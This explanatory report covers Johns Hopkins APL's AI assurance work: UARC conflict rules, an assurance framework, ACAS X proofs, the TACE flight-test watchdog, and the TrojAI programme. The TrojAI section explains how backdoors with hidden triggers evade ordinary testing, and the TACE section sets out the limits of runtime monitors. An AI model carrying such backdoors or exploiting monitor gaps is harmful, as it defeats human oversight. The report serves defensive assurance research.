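# The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and its AI assurance work

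## What the laboratory is and what it means by AI assurance

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) is a not-for-profit research centre in Laurel, Maryland. It designs, prototypes and tests technology for the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025), the intelligence agencies, NASA and other federal agencies. It began in 1942 as a wartime laboratory for the proximity fuze, a radio device that sets off a shell when it comes near its target, and later moved into missiles, satellites and spacecraft. APL's *Artificial Intelligence* page traces its work on autonomy to the 1970s and the Tomahawk cruise missile, which finds its position by matching altimeter readings to stored elevation maps.

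More recent projects include TACE, a watchdog program for flight tests, and mathematical proofs about ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. APL has also worked on the AlphaDogfight air combat trials, the GenWar tools for war-gaming, and TrojAI, a programme on backdoors in AI models. Each raises the question of how far people can rely on a machine's choices, and on what evidence.

APL has more than 9,000 staff and is the largest centre of its type in the country, according to its *Leadership* page. APL's *Dave Van Wie Named Next Director* reports that David Van Wie, who joined in 1983, became its ninth director in July 2025. APL's *2025 Annual Report* lists 190 government sponsors and 475 industry partners for fiscal 2025. Johns Hopkins University reported $1.69 billion in contract revenue from the laboratory for fiscal 2019, and the laboratory's annual budget has since passed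 $2 billion. Much of the defence money comes through one large contract, which the Navy awarded without competition in 2022. GovConWire's *Johns Hopkins APL Books Potential $10.6B Contract for DOD RDT&E Services* put its value at $4.4 billion over five years, or $10.6 billion over ten if the Navy takes up every option.

### An adviser that also builds

The Navy could skip the competition because APL is a university affiliated research center, or UARC. A UARC is a non-profit laboratory, tied to a university, that maintains technical skills the Department of Defense considers essential. Federal law lets the department award contracts to such a laboratory without competition to preserve those skills. The department made the category official in 1996, and its *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers* page lists fifteen UARCs and gives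 the Navy as APL's primary sponsor.

The status also carries restrictions. Under the Department of Defense's *Engagement Guide* (2013), a UARC may compete for science and technology work, but it generally may not bid against companies for development or production contracts that draw on expertise it gained through non-competitive funding. If it opens its capabilities to one company, it must open them equally to all. It may work for industry, but must first screen and document each proposal. In return, it sees government and company data, some of it proprietary, that an ordinary contractor would not. A company has less to fear from showing its designs to a laboratory that cannot bid against it.

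The department describes UARCs as "independent, trusted advisors and honest brokers". APL's description of its own AI work is slightly at odds with that: "We develop, test, and validate AI technologies before transitioning them to operational environments". The guide also lists drafting statements of work, advising the boards that choose contractors, and helping to evaluate a contractor's performance as common tasks for UARCs. APL can therefore build a prototype, advise the Navy on what to buy, and test the result, while the same sponsor pays for all three.

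The official reply is a set of conflict-of-interest rules. The guide defines a conflict as "conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgment", or circumstances that give one contractor an unfair advantage in a procurement. It separates organisational conflicts, which come from a contractor's business relationships, from personal ones, which come from an employee's private interests. The Department of Defense's *University Affiliated Research Center (UARC) Management Plan* (2010) requires every UARC to have a comprehensive policy on both. The office that awards a contract must make sure the policy exists and complies with the rules. The primary sponsor reviews it about every five years, when the main contract comes up for renewal, and reports its findings to the Pentagon's research leadership. Johns Hopkins APL calls its own restrictions "strict".

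These rules seem well suited to preventing commercial conflicts of interest. APL has no shareholders, and it cannot easily use an advisory role to win production work. The rules are weaker against a laboratory's bias towards its own designs. The phrase "conflicting roles" could cover a team that grades its own prototype, but the management plan does not require separate staff, let alone a separate organisation, to test what a UARC has built. The Navy is also both APL's main sponsor and the body that chairs the review of its independence. APL's internal policy may well be stricter than the Pentagon's minimum, and the Pentagon's text has probably changed too, since the 2025 annual report quotes a "Department of War" edition of the guide. None of this is evidence that APL's findings are biased, but it matters, for any particular result, who built the system, who tested it and who paid.

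### Assurance, with a drone as the example

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that an AI system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. AI assurance is the work of producing that confidence, which applies only while the system operates within its defined scope and must last from the system's design to its disposal.

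A drone that carries supplies across a military base might use a trained camera model to check that nobody is standing on the landing pad. *Test and evaluation* means collecting data on how the drone behaves under stated conditions and judging the data against stated criteria, such as fewer than one missed person in 1,000 landings. Suppose testers put dummies on the pad and fly 1,000 approaches, and the drone aborts every landing. When *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3/*n*, so this result supports only a rate below about 3 in 1,000. The testers would need roughly 3,000 faultless approaches to meet the criterion at that level of confidence. Even then, the result would hold only for conditions like those of the test, so approaches flown in daylight would provide little evidence about performance at dusk.

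The test result is one part of an *assurance case*, a set of claims, the evidence for them, and the argument that connects the two. The top claim might be that the drone will not land on anyone during its approved use. That claim depends on three narrower ones: the camera model recognises people in the light and weather of that base, the drone climbs away if the camera fails, and no one can load a new version of the model without repeating the tests. The flight data support only the first. The second needs an analysis of the control software, and the third needs records of who changed what.

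The camera model is the hard part to assure. Elsewhere in the drone's software, a line of code may send it home when the battery falls below 20%. An engineer can read that line, and a tester can try it at 19, 20 and 21%. But no line of code defines what a person looks like. The model learned that from its training images, and if few of them show people in rain ponchos, it may fail to recognise people wearing them. Testers who use similar images may miss the gap too. Kapusta and colleagues point out that slight changes to a model's input can produce large changes in its output, and that there is usually no formal theory to guarantee its behaviour. A model can also get worse without being modified, because the surroundings or the sensors change, and retraining can introduce new faults along with improvements.

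An adversary could also paint a pattern on the pad that confuses the camera. Lugo and Davis (2026) add, in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, that a model from an outside supplier can contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the input. Kapusta and colleagues argue that the military's usual division of labour is bad at catching such problems. A robot can pass both its security and safety reviews and still be unsafe, because the security team may test its software only for familiar weaknesses and the safety board may check only that its mechanical parts are reliable, so neither tests what the robot would do when shown a doctored image.

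### The 2025 framework

They propose a single process that gathers the safety, security, legal and performance evidence into one argument. The argument's top claim is the same for every system and repeats the definition of assurance. Developers break it into sub-claims that suit their system. A system counts as assured once its stakeholders have enough confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case for it.

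In the first phase, *prepare for assurance*, the developer starts an assurance plan. The plan describes the mission need, the system, its expected use and foreseeable misuse, its AI components and their data, and who will be accountable for the system's effects. The developer then writes the claims and decides what kinds of evidence will support them and how reviewers will accept or reject the case. For the drone, the developer must state in this phase whether night flights are in scope.

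In the second phase, *establish assurance*, the team plans an assessment, carries it out, analyses the results, fixes what it can and checks that the fixes worked. Assessments include simulations, audits and surveys as well as tests. The team looks for hazards in early rounds and tries the system in realistic conditions in later ones. It adds the evidence to the assurance cases and repeats the process until the reviewers accept the top-level case.

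*Maintain assurance* starts when the system enters service. Its operators watch for accidents and data drift, and track which version is running where. They reassess the system at regular intervals, after any major change, and whenever an unforeseen risk appears. If the drone's camera model were retrained, the team would probably return to the second phase.

The essential documents are the assurance plan and the assurance cases. The framework is meant to save time by letting a programme use its existing safety, cybersecurity and test reports as evidence. Some systems would need extra documents, such as an assessment of adversarial attacks.

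The framework does not prescribe a level of performance or risk, a method of risk assessment, or a division of roles. The developer sets the criteria by which others express their confidence, so a weak case could pass every step if the reviewers were lenient. Kapusta and colleagues accept that practical use will require more detail. They offer a process, some definitions and a discussion, but no trial on a real system.

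Only the last of the paper's seven listed authors, Shelby Holdren, is from APL. The first author, Ariel Kapusta, belongs to the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, and the other five worked in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The paper does not specify who contributed what, though it acknowledges that many of its concepts align with a process MITRE published in 2024. It is fairest to call it a Pentagon and MITRE framework with an APL co-author, and it does not commit APL to working this way.

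### Who does the work at Johns Hopkins

APL's research on AI, robotics and neuroscience centres on the Intelligent Systems Center. Johns Hopkins APL's *Robust and Resilient AI* page describes studies of how models fail under attack or in unfamiliar conditions, methods for finding and removing backdoors, and the evaluation of newer technologies such as generative AI. The centre treats evaluation as a research subject and regularly releases datasets, benchmarks and tools to the public. Outsiders can try the published tools themselves, which partly addresses the worry about independence. But the same page describes the centre's "core mission" as combining APL's role as trusted adviser with its research programme.

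The Institute for Assured Autonomy is a joint venture between APL and the university's Whiting School of Engineering. It started with $30 million from the university president's office, whereas most of APL's money comes from government sponsors. LaPointe, Dahbura and colleagues (2021), in *The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy*, wrote that nobody could yet vouch that autonomous systems are always safe, secure and reliable. They organised the institute's work under three pillars: technology, which covers reliability and resistance to attack; ecosystem, which covers how autonomous systems interact with people, older machines and one another; and policy and governance, which covers law, ethics and public trust.

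The first ten projects shared $6.5 million over two years, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Advancing Safety of AI and Autonomous Machines in Society*. In one of them, RADICS, an AI managed traffic on a simulated highway network while a separate program monitored the AI. When the monitor detected or predicted a failure, it handed control to a conventional program until the danger had passed. Engineers call this runtime assurance. Another project compared successive versions of autonomy software to find what updates had broken. A third combined traffic simulations of a Baltimore community with opinion surveys to develop policies for self-driving cars.

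The institute's current work is harder to establish. In 2024 it led the university's part in the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 200 organisations convened by the Commerce Department to develop standards for AI safety. Johns Hopkins APL also joined, with the Intelligent Systems Center overseeing its institute activities. In early 2026 APL's page on robust AI still described close collaboration with the institute. In its 2025 annual report, however, APL says it works with more than a dozen Johns Hopkins centres and names three, not including the institute. This is weak evidence, but it suggests the institute has a lower profile. The Commerce Department renamed the consortium's parent body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and it is unclear whether APL is still active in the consortium.

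### The Pentagon's rules in late 2026

The rules that affect APL's testing come from many documents. The central one for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 edition requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before fielding, and calls for realistic testing. By July 2026 its terms were in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued that the definitions should be updated because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition matters to testers because it determines which systems need the extra review.

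For AI more generally, the Pentagon has a 2020 instruction on testing, another from the same year on buying software, and supplementary AI guidance from its digital office. Lugo and Davis examined how well these fit together as of November 2025. They took two invented programmes, an AI that recommends targets and a conventional flight planner, through the planning stage of a software purchase, and noted where the rules gave explicit, partial or no direction. The rules covered ordinary software needs reasonably well, but gave weak or no direction on training data, tracing a model's versions, what should trigger retraining, and handling drift. Lugo and Davis concluded that programme offices fall back on inconsistent local interpretation. They studied only the documents, so some offices may do better in practice than the rules suggest.

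Meanwhile, the military is under pressure to move faster. In June 2026 President Trump directed it to speed up its adoption of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered a single manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). By December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

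With general rules this loose, much depends on what each office asks its testers to do. In February 2026, for example, the Navy placed a one-year, $500,000 order with APL on behalf of the Marine Corps Training and Education Command to test a large language model (an AI model trained on text that answers or acts through language). Govly's *Johns Hopkins Univ Awarded Delivery Order for AI Assurance Testing* (2026) describes the task only as "USMC TECOM LLM AI ASSURANCE TESTING" and gives no criteria for passing.

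## Proving and enforcing safe flight: ACAS X and TACE

Airliners carry a device called TCAS that watches for other aircraft and, when a collision looks likely, tells the pilots to climb or descend. It is the last line of defence for when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has developed a successor, ACAS X. TCAS follows rules engineers wrote by hand, but ACAS X takes its advice from a table of numbers that a computer optimised. No engineer decided what it should advise in a particular encounter, and the table is too large to check by reading.

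### How ACAS X chooses its advice

The developers described an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to various later situations with known probabilities. The model gives a large penalty for a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically, and a small penalty for an alert (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*). For every situation on a grid, a computer calculates the expected score of each possible piece of advice.

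In flight, ACAS X estimates the current situation, interpolates between the nearest grid points and picks the advice with the best score. It can issue new advice every second. Extra rules adjust the scores near the ground, or when the other aircraft has the same equipment. The airliner version has 16 vertical instructions, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 ft per minute", plus "clear of conflict", which requires no action. Alerts carry a penalty because pilots lose trust in a system that interrupts them too often. This penalty may slightly increase risk in exchange for fewer alerts.

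### The 2015 verification

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) checked the table by formal verification. This means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking the steps, that a model of a system always has some property. Four of the seven authors were at Carnegie Mellon University and three at APL. The check was done from inside the programme, since the FAA's TCAS office paid for it and the team worked closely with the ACAS X developers.

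The researchers could not prove that ACAS X prevents every collision, because no advice can help two aircraft that are already too close to avoid each other. Instead, they worked out in three steps when the system's advice is provably safe.

They began by defining a *safe region* for each instruction: the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who obeys it cannot have a near mid-air collision. Suppose the instruction is to climb at 1,500 ft per minute (25 ft/s), and the other aircraft, the intruder, is flying level. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at no less than a quarter of *g*, or about 8 ft/s². The lowest path that obeys the instruction is then a curve followed by a straight climb at 25 ft/s. Let *p*(*t*) be its height after *t* seconds, measured from the pilot's starting altitude. An intruder at distance *r* and height *h*, closing at speed *v*, is in the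 safe region if at every future moment

|*r* − *vt*| > 500 ft, or *h* < *p*(*t*) − 100 ft.

In other words, the intruder is always either outside the width of the puck or below it. Climbing harder only widens the gap. The team also derived equivalent inequalities that don't refer to future time, so a computer can test any one situation with simple arithmetic.

To prove that these regions are safe, the team modeled the system's discrete choices together with the continuous motion of the aircraft, and used KeYmaera, a theorem prover built for such models. In each cycle of the model, ACAS X either keeps its current instruction or issues another whose safe region contains the intruder. The pilot chooses any acceleration that obeys the instruction, the aircraft move according to the equations of motion, and the cycle can repeat any number of times. The team proved that no run starting in a safe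 region leads to a near mid-air collision. A second version of the model lets the pilot accelerate up or down at up to *g*/3 for a few seconds before obeying. The proofs do not depend on the contents of the table, so they remain valid when the developers change it.

The team compared the safe regions with the advice in Run 13, the latest version of the table. They checked 648,591,384,375 grid points, each a combination of distance, relative motion, vertical speeds, height difference and previous advice. With a 3-second pilot delay, 97.7% of the points were "safe or unresolvable" and 2.3%, about 15 billion, were counterexamples. With an immediate pilot response, the figures were 97.6% and 2.4%.

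The 97.7% combines situations where the table's advice is provably safe with situations where no available advice is provably safe. It also gives every grid point equal weight, however rarely aircraft meet in that way, so it is not a safety rate. The comparison did not cover the extra rules for the ground and for coordination between aircraft. It also did not cover interpolation between grid points, which can select an instruction that is not the best at any of the surrounding points.

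Some of the counterexamples are false alarms. A point counts as a counterexample if the table's advice fails the test and another instruction would pass. But the test assumes the pilot follows the first instruction forever, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse it a second later. The team also thought its regions for "clear of conflict" might be too cautious.

Other assumptions make the results too optimistic: both aircraft fly in straight lines, ACAS X knows exactly where they are, and the pilot always obeys. But The Air Current cites FAA figures from 2025 showing that only 65% of pilots comply with TCAS instructions to climb and 70% with instructions to descend. In an assurance case, the proof could support the claim that the advice is safe if followed, but showing that pilots will follow it would require other evidence.

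### A counterexample worked through

In one counterexample from the immediate-response comparison, two aircraft 4,000 ft apart are flying towards each other and closing at 180 ft/s, so they will pass after 4,000/180 = 22.2 seconds. The intruder is 1,200 ft higher and descending at 50 ft/s, while the pilot's own aircraft is climbing at 50 ft/s.

If the pilot keeps climbing, the aircraft gains 50 × 22.2 = 1,111 ft by the time the two pass. The intruder has by then descended to 1,200 − 1,111 = 89 ft above the pilot's starting altitude, so the pilot passes about 1,022 ft above it. The two aircraft cross in altitude after 12 seconds, when they are still 1,840 ft apart.

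The table's advice, however, is "do not climb". Levelling off at a quarter of *g* takes 50/8.05 = 6.2 seconds, during which the aircraft rises another 50²/(2 × 8.05) = 155 ft. It then stays at that height while the intruder keeps descending. After about 21 seconds the two aircraft are at the same altitude, roughly 240 ft apart. After 22.2 seconds the vertical gap is 155 − 89 = 66 ft, inside the 100 ft limit, so the advice has caused a near mid-air collision in a crossing that would otherwise have been safe.

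A major cause was the table's inaccurate timing of the horizontal approach, so the developers began improving the timing estimates. The counterexamples also gave them a large set of stress tests for simulation.

Later proofs relaxed some of the assumptions. Jeannin and colleagues (2016) defined regions for advice that is acceptable only because ACAS X can still correct it. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, treated the encounter as a game in which the intruder can also manoeuvre, within limits. They proved that, under certain conditions, the pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision. This is a stronger result about what is possible, but it does not show that the ACAS X table would recommend that manoeuvre.

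### Where ACAS X stands

In 2015 the developers expected ACAS X to enter service around 2020. The FAA approved a standard for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, in 2020, but The Air Current reported in 2026 that the agency had not yet certified a commercial product. Because the rules require ACAS Xa only on entirely new aircraft types, a product manager at the equipment maker ACSS expects it to arrive between 2035 and 2040, according to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026). The promised benefits over TCAS are 65% fewer nuisance alerts and a 20% lower risk of collision.

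The January 2025 collision of an airliner and a Black Hawk helicopter near Washington, which killed 67 people, may speed the adoption of ACAS X. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on aircraft that must now carry TCAS. A House bill would have ordered an upgrade to ACAS Xa, according to a March 2026 summary by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026). In December, House and Senate committees reached a final agreement on aviation safety legislation, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). ACAS X needs ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. Daleo (2026), in *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*, reports that the agreed bill would require many aircraft to use ADS-B In and would fulfil some of the NTSB's recommendations.

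The crash also exposed a limit that the proofs do not address. It happened about 300 ft above the ground, and TCAS does not tell pilots to climb or descend when they are below 1,000 ft. ACAS Xa has the same cut-off, so it would not have told the airliner's pilots to climb either. An earlier warning might still have helped, since NTSB investigators found that ACAS X would have alerted the helicopter's crew 73 seconds before impact.

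### From a proof to a fallback controller

In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues, mostly from APL, turned their safety proofs into a controller that could correct ACAS X in flight. This is runtime assurance, as in the RADICS traffic project, with ACAS X as the primary controller and the new controller as its fallback.

The fallback controller sorts situations by how much time is left to act. In a *safeable* state it does nothing, because a safe plan will still exist at the next decision. In a *critical* state it must start a safe plan immediately. In an *unsafe* state no plan is guaranteed safe, so it picks the one with the largest worst-case vertical gap. The fallback relies only on the range of actions the primary controller might take, not on how that controller works, so in principle the primary could be a neural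 network.

The team tested the fallback on Run 14 of ACAS X, using 12,109 simulated encounters in which the table's advice could lead a pilot who followed it into a near mid-air collision. When the sensor errors stayed within the proof's assumptions, the fallback prevented every near mid-air collision. The team then added realistic tracking errors that the fallback was not set up for, so the guarantee no longer held. ACAS X alone had near mid-air collisions in about 90% of these encounters, and adding the fallback cut that to about 45%.

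The tracker's errors were large. In one encounter, the true horizontal distance fell from 600 to 500 ft within seconds, while the tracker's estimate rose from 50 to 800 ft. The developers made the tracking more stable in later versions.

In 500,000 more typical encounters, the fallback lowered the probability of a near mid-air collision by only 3.6%, from 1.69 to 1.63 in 10,000. That difference is less than twice the combined standard deviation of the two estimates, so it is better evidence that the fallback does no harm than that it helps. The small difference also suggests that the usual statistical tests include very few of the dangerous cases that the proofs uncovered.

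### When two controllers get in each other's way

*Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) describes how, in this design, the fallback and the primary controller can interfere with each other until neither makes progress. If a drone had to photograph a mast just inside the fallback's safety margin, for example, the primary controller would fly towards the mast, the fallback would turn the drone away and hand back control, and the primary would fly towards the mast again. The drone would keep repeating this without hitting anything or taking the photograph.

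APL therefore also tried to prove that a learned controller is safe by itself. The researchers worked with small neural networks made of rectified linear units, each of which either passes on its input or outputs zero. For any fixed set of active units, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. A program called an SMT solver can then search for an input that makes the network break a safety rule. If it proves that none exists, the network always obeys the rule. The search is difficult because a network with 50 units has up to 2⁵⁰, or about a thousand trillion, combinations of active units, although a solver can rule out many at once.

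The team verified a network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to avoid aircraft collisions, using safeable states to reduce the range of inputs it had to check. It also found a way to adjust a network's weights to guarantee the right outputs for a finite set of examples, but not for the inputs between them. Kouskoulas and colleagues accept that guarantees over all possible inputs are, in general, too difficult to obtain. An outside monitor remains the more practical option for large learned systems.

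### How TACE works

TACE, short for Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex, Interactive Environments, is APL's monitor for flight tests. A self-flying aircraft has autonomy software that decides where to go and an autopilot that carries out its commands. TACE sits between the two, relaying commands to the autopilot and the aircraft's position, speed and orientation back to the autonomy software. Meanwhile, a program called the Watchdog compares the flight with limits the test director has set.

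*Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) lists four kinds of violation: crossing the range boundary or entering a no-go zone, coming too close to another aircraft, exceeding an aircraft limit such as maximum bank angle, and losing the radio link. When the Watchdog detects one, it cuts off the autonomy software and commands the autopilot directly, usually to fly to a safe point and circle there. The test director then decides whether to resume. The Watchdog runs on board, so it can act even when the link to the ground fails. For Edwards Air Force Base in California, the designers put it on a separate processor so that a crash in the autonomy software could not disable it.

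The Watchdog can contain mistakes too. *Exploring Novel Approaches to the TACE Watchdog* (2017) reports that in early testing the Watchdog's model reached a point where none of its states applied, which left a simulated aircraft adrift. Lowman and Van Besien proposed translating each model into logical conditions, such as "at least one state is always active", and having a solver prove them before the flight.

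The boundary rule in their example takes effect only when the aircraft reaches the line, which leaves no room to turn. In a level turn at 45 degrees of bank, a drone flying at 30 knots needs about 80 ft to stop moving towards the boundary, and a jet at 250 knots needs about 5,500 ft. A *predictive* geofence intervenes early enough to leave that room. APL extended its collision avoidance proofs to design one for the Air Force Research Laboratory, as part of a verified watchdog for autonomous aircraft tests.

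TACE also controls what the autonomy software perceives, so testers can mix real aircraft with simulated ones, some operated by people and some by software. A simulated opponent lets them stress the software without risking a second aircraft. In one scenario for Edwards, two real drones searched for a simulated ground vehicle. When one found it, the other flew over to join in and came too close, so the Watchdog sent them to separate holding points.

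### The flight tests

The first live tests took place at the Army's Aberdeen Test Center in Maryland. In *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (2015), Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues designed flights to make a small drone's autonomy software break its limits, and reported that TACE could stop it. In 2018, Lutz and colleagues described ten successful scenarios for Edwards, each harder than the last.

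The test force at Edwards first flew TACE on February 26–28, 2019, according to the Air Force's own report, *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test* (Thuloweit, 2019), published on March 6, 2019. An official photograph by Thuloweit dated February 27, 2019 confirms the timing, although the web address of Kucinski's article on the flights, *Air Force tests fully autonomous UAS control system*, points to March 2018. In these flights, TACE turned a hand-launched Lynx drone back from a virtual border, and the drone tracked a simulated vehicle without human commands. The ten scenarios in the 2018 paper were evidently earlier work.

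On July 25, 2019, the same test force flew TACE on a 12-foot jet capable of about 250 knots. According to Casem (2019), in *TACE lays down foundation for future UAV test safety*, the plan was to let the autonomy software fly the aircraft out of its permitted area and have TACE bring it back. The flight supported Skyborg, an Air Force programme to develop autonomous aircraft.

TACE is APL's product, so it helps that an Air Force unit also tested it. But these accounts omit how often TACE intervened, how often it did so needlessly, and whether it ever failed. Even if the ten scenarios from 2018 counted as independent trials, ten successes would rule out only failure rates above about one in four.

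In 2023 APL announced that TACE would supply the watchdog and the simulated environments for Autonomy Prime, an Air Force programme for testing companies' autonomy software quickly and cheaply. APL's *Runtime Safety Assurance for AFWERX Autonomy Prime* describes the role but gives no test results, and no flight results from 2025 or 2026 appear to be public.

### What a monitor cannot catch

Lutz and colleagues suggest that the same approach could protect autonomous systems in military service as well as in tests. That would be harder, because a test range nearly always has somewhere safe to circle, but flying to a fixed point and circling could be the most dangerous option over defended territory.

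A more basic limit is that TACE can enforce only rules that somebody has written down. Scheidt and colleagues rightly claim only that, in the Aberdeen flights, TACE could prevent actions that "test personnel have characterized as unsafe". If the two drones at Edwards had followed the wrong vehicle while staying inside the boundary, keeping their distance and banking gently, the Watchdog would not have intervened. With an armed aircraft, the same gap could allow an attack on the wrong target. Testers can add a rule against this, but the Watchdog would then need to recognise the right target, which it cannot do from position, speed and bank angle. It would probably need its own trained perception model, with the same weaknesses as the one it was meant to guard against.

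## Testing for hidden backdoors: the TrojAI programme

A trained perception model can also fail because somebody planted a *backdoor*, or trojan, that has no effect until its trigger appears. A model that reads traffic signs might recognise every ordinary stop sign but mistake one with a small red polygon on it for a speed limit sign. AFCEA, a US military communications association, gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues but could treat anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

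Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because the test images don't contain the trigger. A backdoored model can be as accurate as a clean one on those images, so it passes. Adding more test images barely helps, because the tester doesn't know whether the trigger is a shape, a colour or a filter over the whole picture. Some triggers also work only on one type of sign, or only in one part of the image.

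An organisation can acquire a backdoor without doing anything unusual. Johns Hopkins APL points out that many users buy ready-made models because the best ones are expensive to train, and that those who train their own usually rely on some outside data. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, considers the huge public datasets impractical to secure, and warns that a backdoor could survive when a developer adapts a published model to a new task.

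### The programme and APL's part in it

IARPA announced its TrojAI programme in February 2019 and started it in 2020, aiming to inspect finished models for backdoors without controlling how they were trained. In 2022 IARPA added a second phase, which covered more kinds of AI and was aimed at removing backdoors as well as finding them. In May 2025 AFCEA reported that the programme would end within weeks, after just over 150 publications.

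IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* names four lead organisations that built detectors: the chip designer ARM, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton Labs and SRI International. Four others built the test models and analysed the results: APL, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Sandia National Laboratories and the Software Engineering Institute. APL therefore helped to test the detectors without submitting one of its own, a cleaner separation of roles than with TACE, which APL both built and tested.

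The main account of the results is the programme's final report, by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. Its authors include the programme's manager and members of the teams, so it is partly a self-assessment. It lists twelve APL staff but often leaves unclear which evaluation team did what:

- **Test system.** NIST ran the servers and the public leaderboard. Majurski, Juba and colleagues (2020), in *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, described the early programme as a collaboration between NIST, IARPA and APL.
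- **Causal analysis.** APL led a search for the properties of a model or backdoor that make detection harder, using software called Tetrad. It supplemented a larger study of the detectors, and the small number of models in each round made patterns difficult to extract.
- **Reinforcement learning models.** Reese and colleagues credit these to "the evaluation team". One of the main ideas came from a paper co-written by APL's Chace Ashcraft, so APL probably built at least some of them.
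- **Other analyses of detectors.** Members of NIST, APL and the Software Engineering Institute share the credit for this work as a whole. The account of one important experiment on "natural" trojans names no team, so it is not safe to call it APL's.

### Scoring detectors on withheld models

For each round, the evaluators trained a collection of models on one type of task and put backdoors in about half. They published some of the models as a training set, which the teams used to develop their detectors, and kept a test set and a holdout set at NIST. They produced 19,264 models over the programme. Outsiders could also use the published models. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) used them to test a new detector.

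Each team submitted its detector as a sealed software package, which NIST ran without a network connection, so the teams could not study the withheld models by hand. For each model, the detector returned a probability that a backdoor was present. Teams could resubmit about every 12 hours and might gradually have tuned their detectors to the test set. The holdout set was meant to detect such tuning.

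The first main metric was *cross-entropy*, the average over all models of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower is better. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69, and the target in early rounds was half that. Confident mistakes are penalised heavily, so a detector that calls a clean model 99% likely to be backdoored scores 4.6 on that model. Teams learned to cap their probabilities, which improved their scores but didn't help them find more backdoors.

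The programme later switched to *ROC-AUC* (AUC for short), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC measures only the ranking, so a user still has to choose the score above which to reject a model.

### Weight analysis

*Weight analysis* looks for traces of a backdoor in a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, without running the model. ICSI's version starts with models already labelled clean or backdoored. For each layer, it calculates summary figures such as the smallest, largest and average weight, along with singular values, which describe the structure of the layer's weight matrix. It then trains a classifier on these figures to tell the two groups apart. To check a new model, it calculates the same figures and gives them to the classifier.

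A team at the University of California, San Diego found one reason this can work. In many image models, the final layer has a row of weights for each possible answer. If a trigger has to make the model label any image "speed limit", the model must accept a much wider range of features for that answer than for the others, and that answer's row accumulates unusually large positive weights. The detector adds up the weights in each row and looks for an outlier.

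The method is fast. ICSI's detector took about ten minutes to check all the models in one reinforcement learning round. But the method needs labelled examples, and it produces only a probability, with no trigger to show as evidence. Large models also give an attacker more room to spread a backdoor over many tiny changes.

Another difficulty is that the neurons in a layer can be reordered without affecting what the model does, so two equivalent models may have their weights in different orders. Sorting the weights first raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one set of digit-recognition models. Sorting lowered the score on some other sets because it discards information about position.

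### Trigger inversion

*Trigger inversion* runs the model and works backwards to a possible trigger. In a basic version for images, the detector takes some clean images and picks an answer *t* that an attacker might have wanted. It pastes the same patch on every image, calculates how to change each pixel of the patch to make *t* more likely, makes a small adjustment and repeats. It is looking for a mask *m* (the area covered) and a pattern *d* that minimise

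average of *L*(*f*((1 − *m*)*x* + *md*), *t*) + *λ*|*m*|.

Here *x* is a clean image, *f* is the model, and *L* is large when the model's answer is far from *t*. The last term penalises large patches, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. The detector repeats the search for every possible answer. A big enough patch can fool almost any model, but an answer that needs a much smaller patch than the rest suggests a backdoor.

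This searching takes time. K-Arm, a detector from Purdue University, cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with two earlier methods by concentrating on the answers whose patches are shrinking fastest. Scanning was even slower for models that locate several objects in a picture. In a round that allowed ten minutes per model, existing scanners needed about 50 hours, while Purdue's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds.

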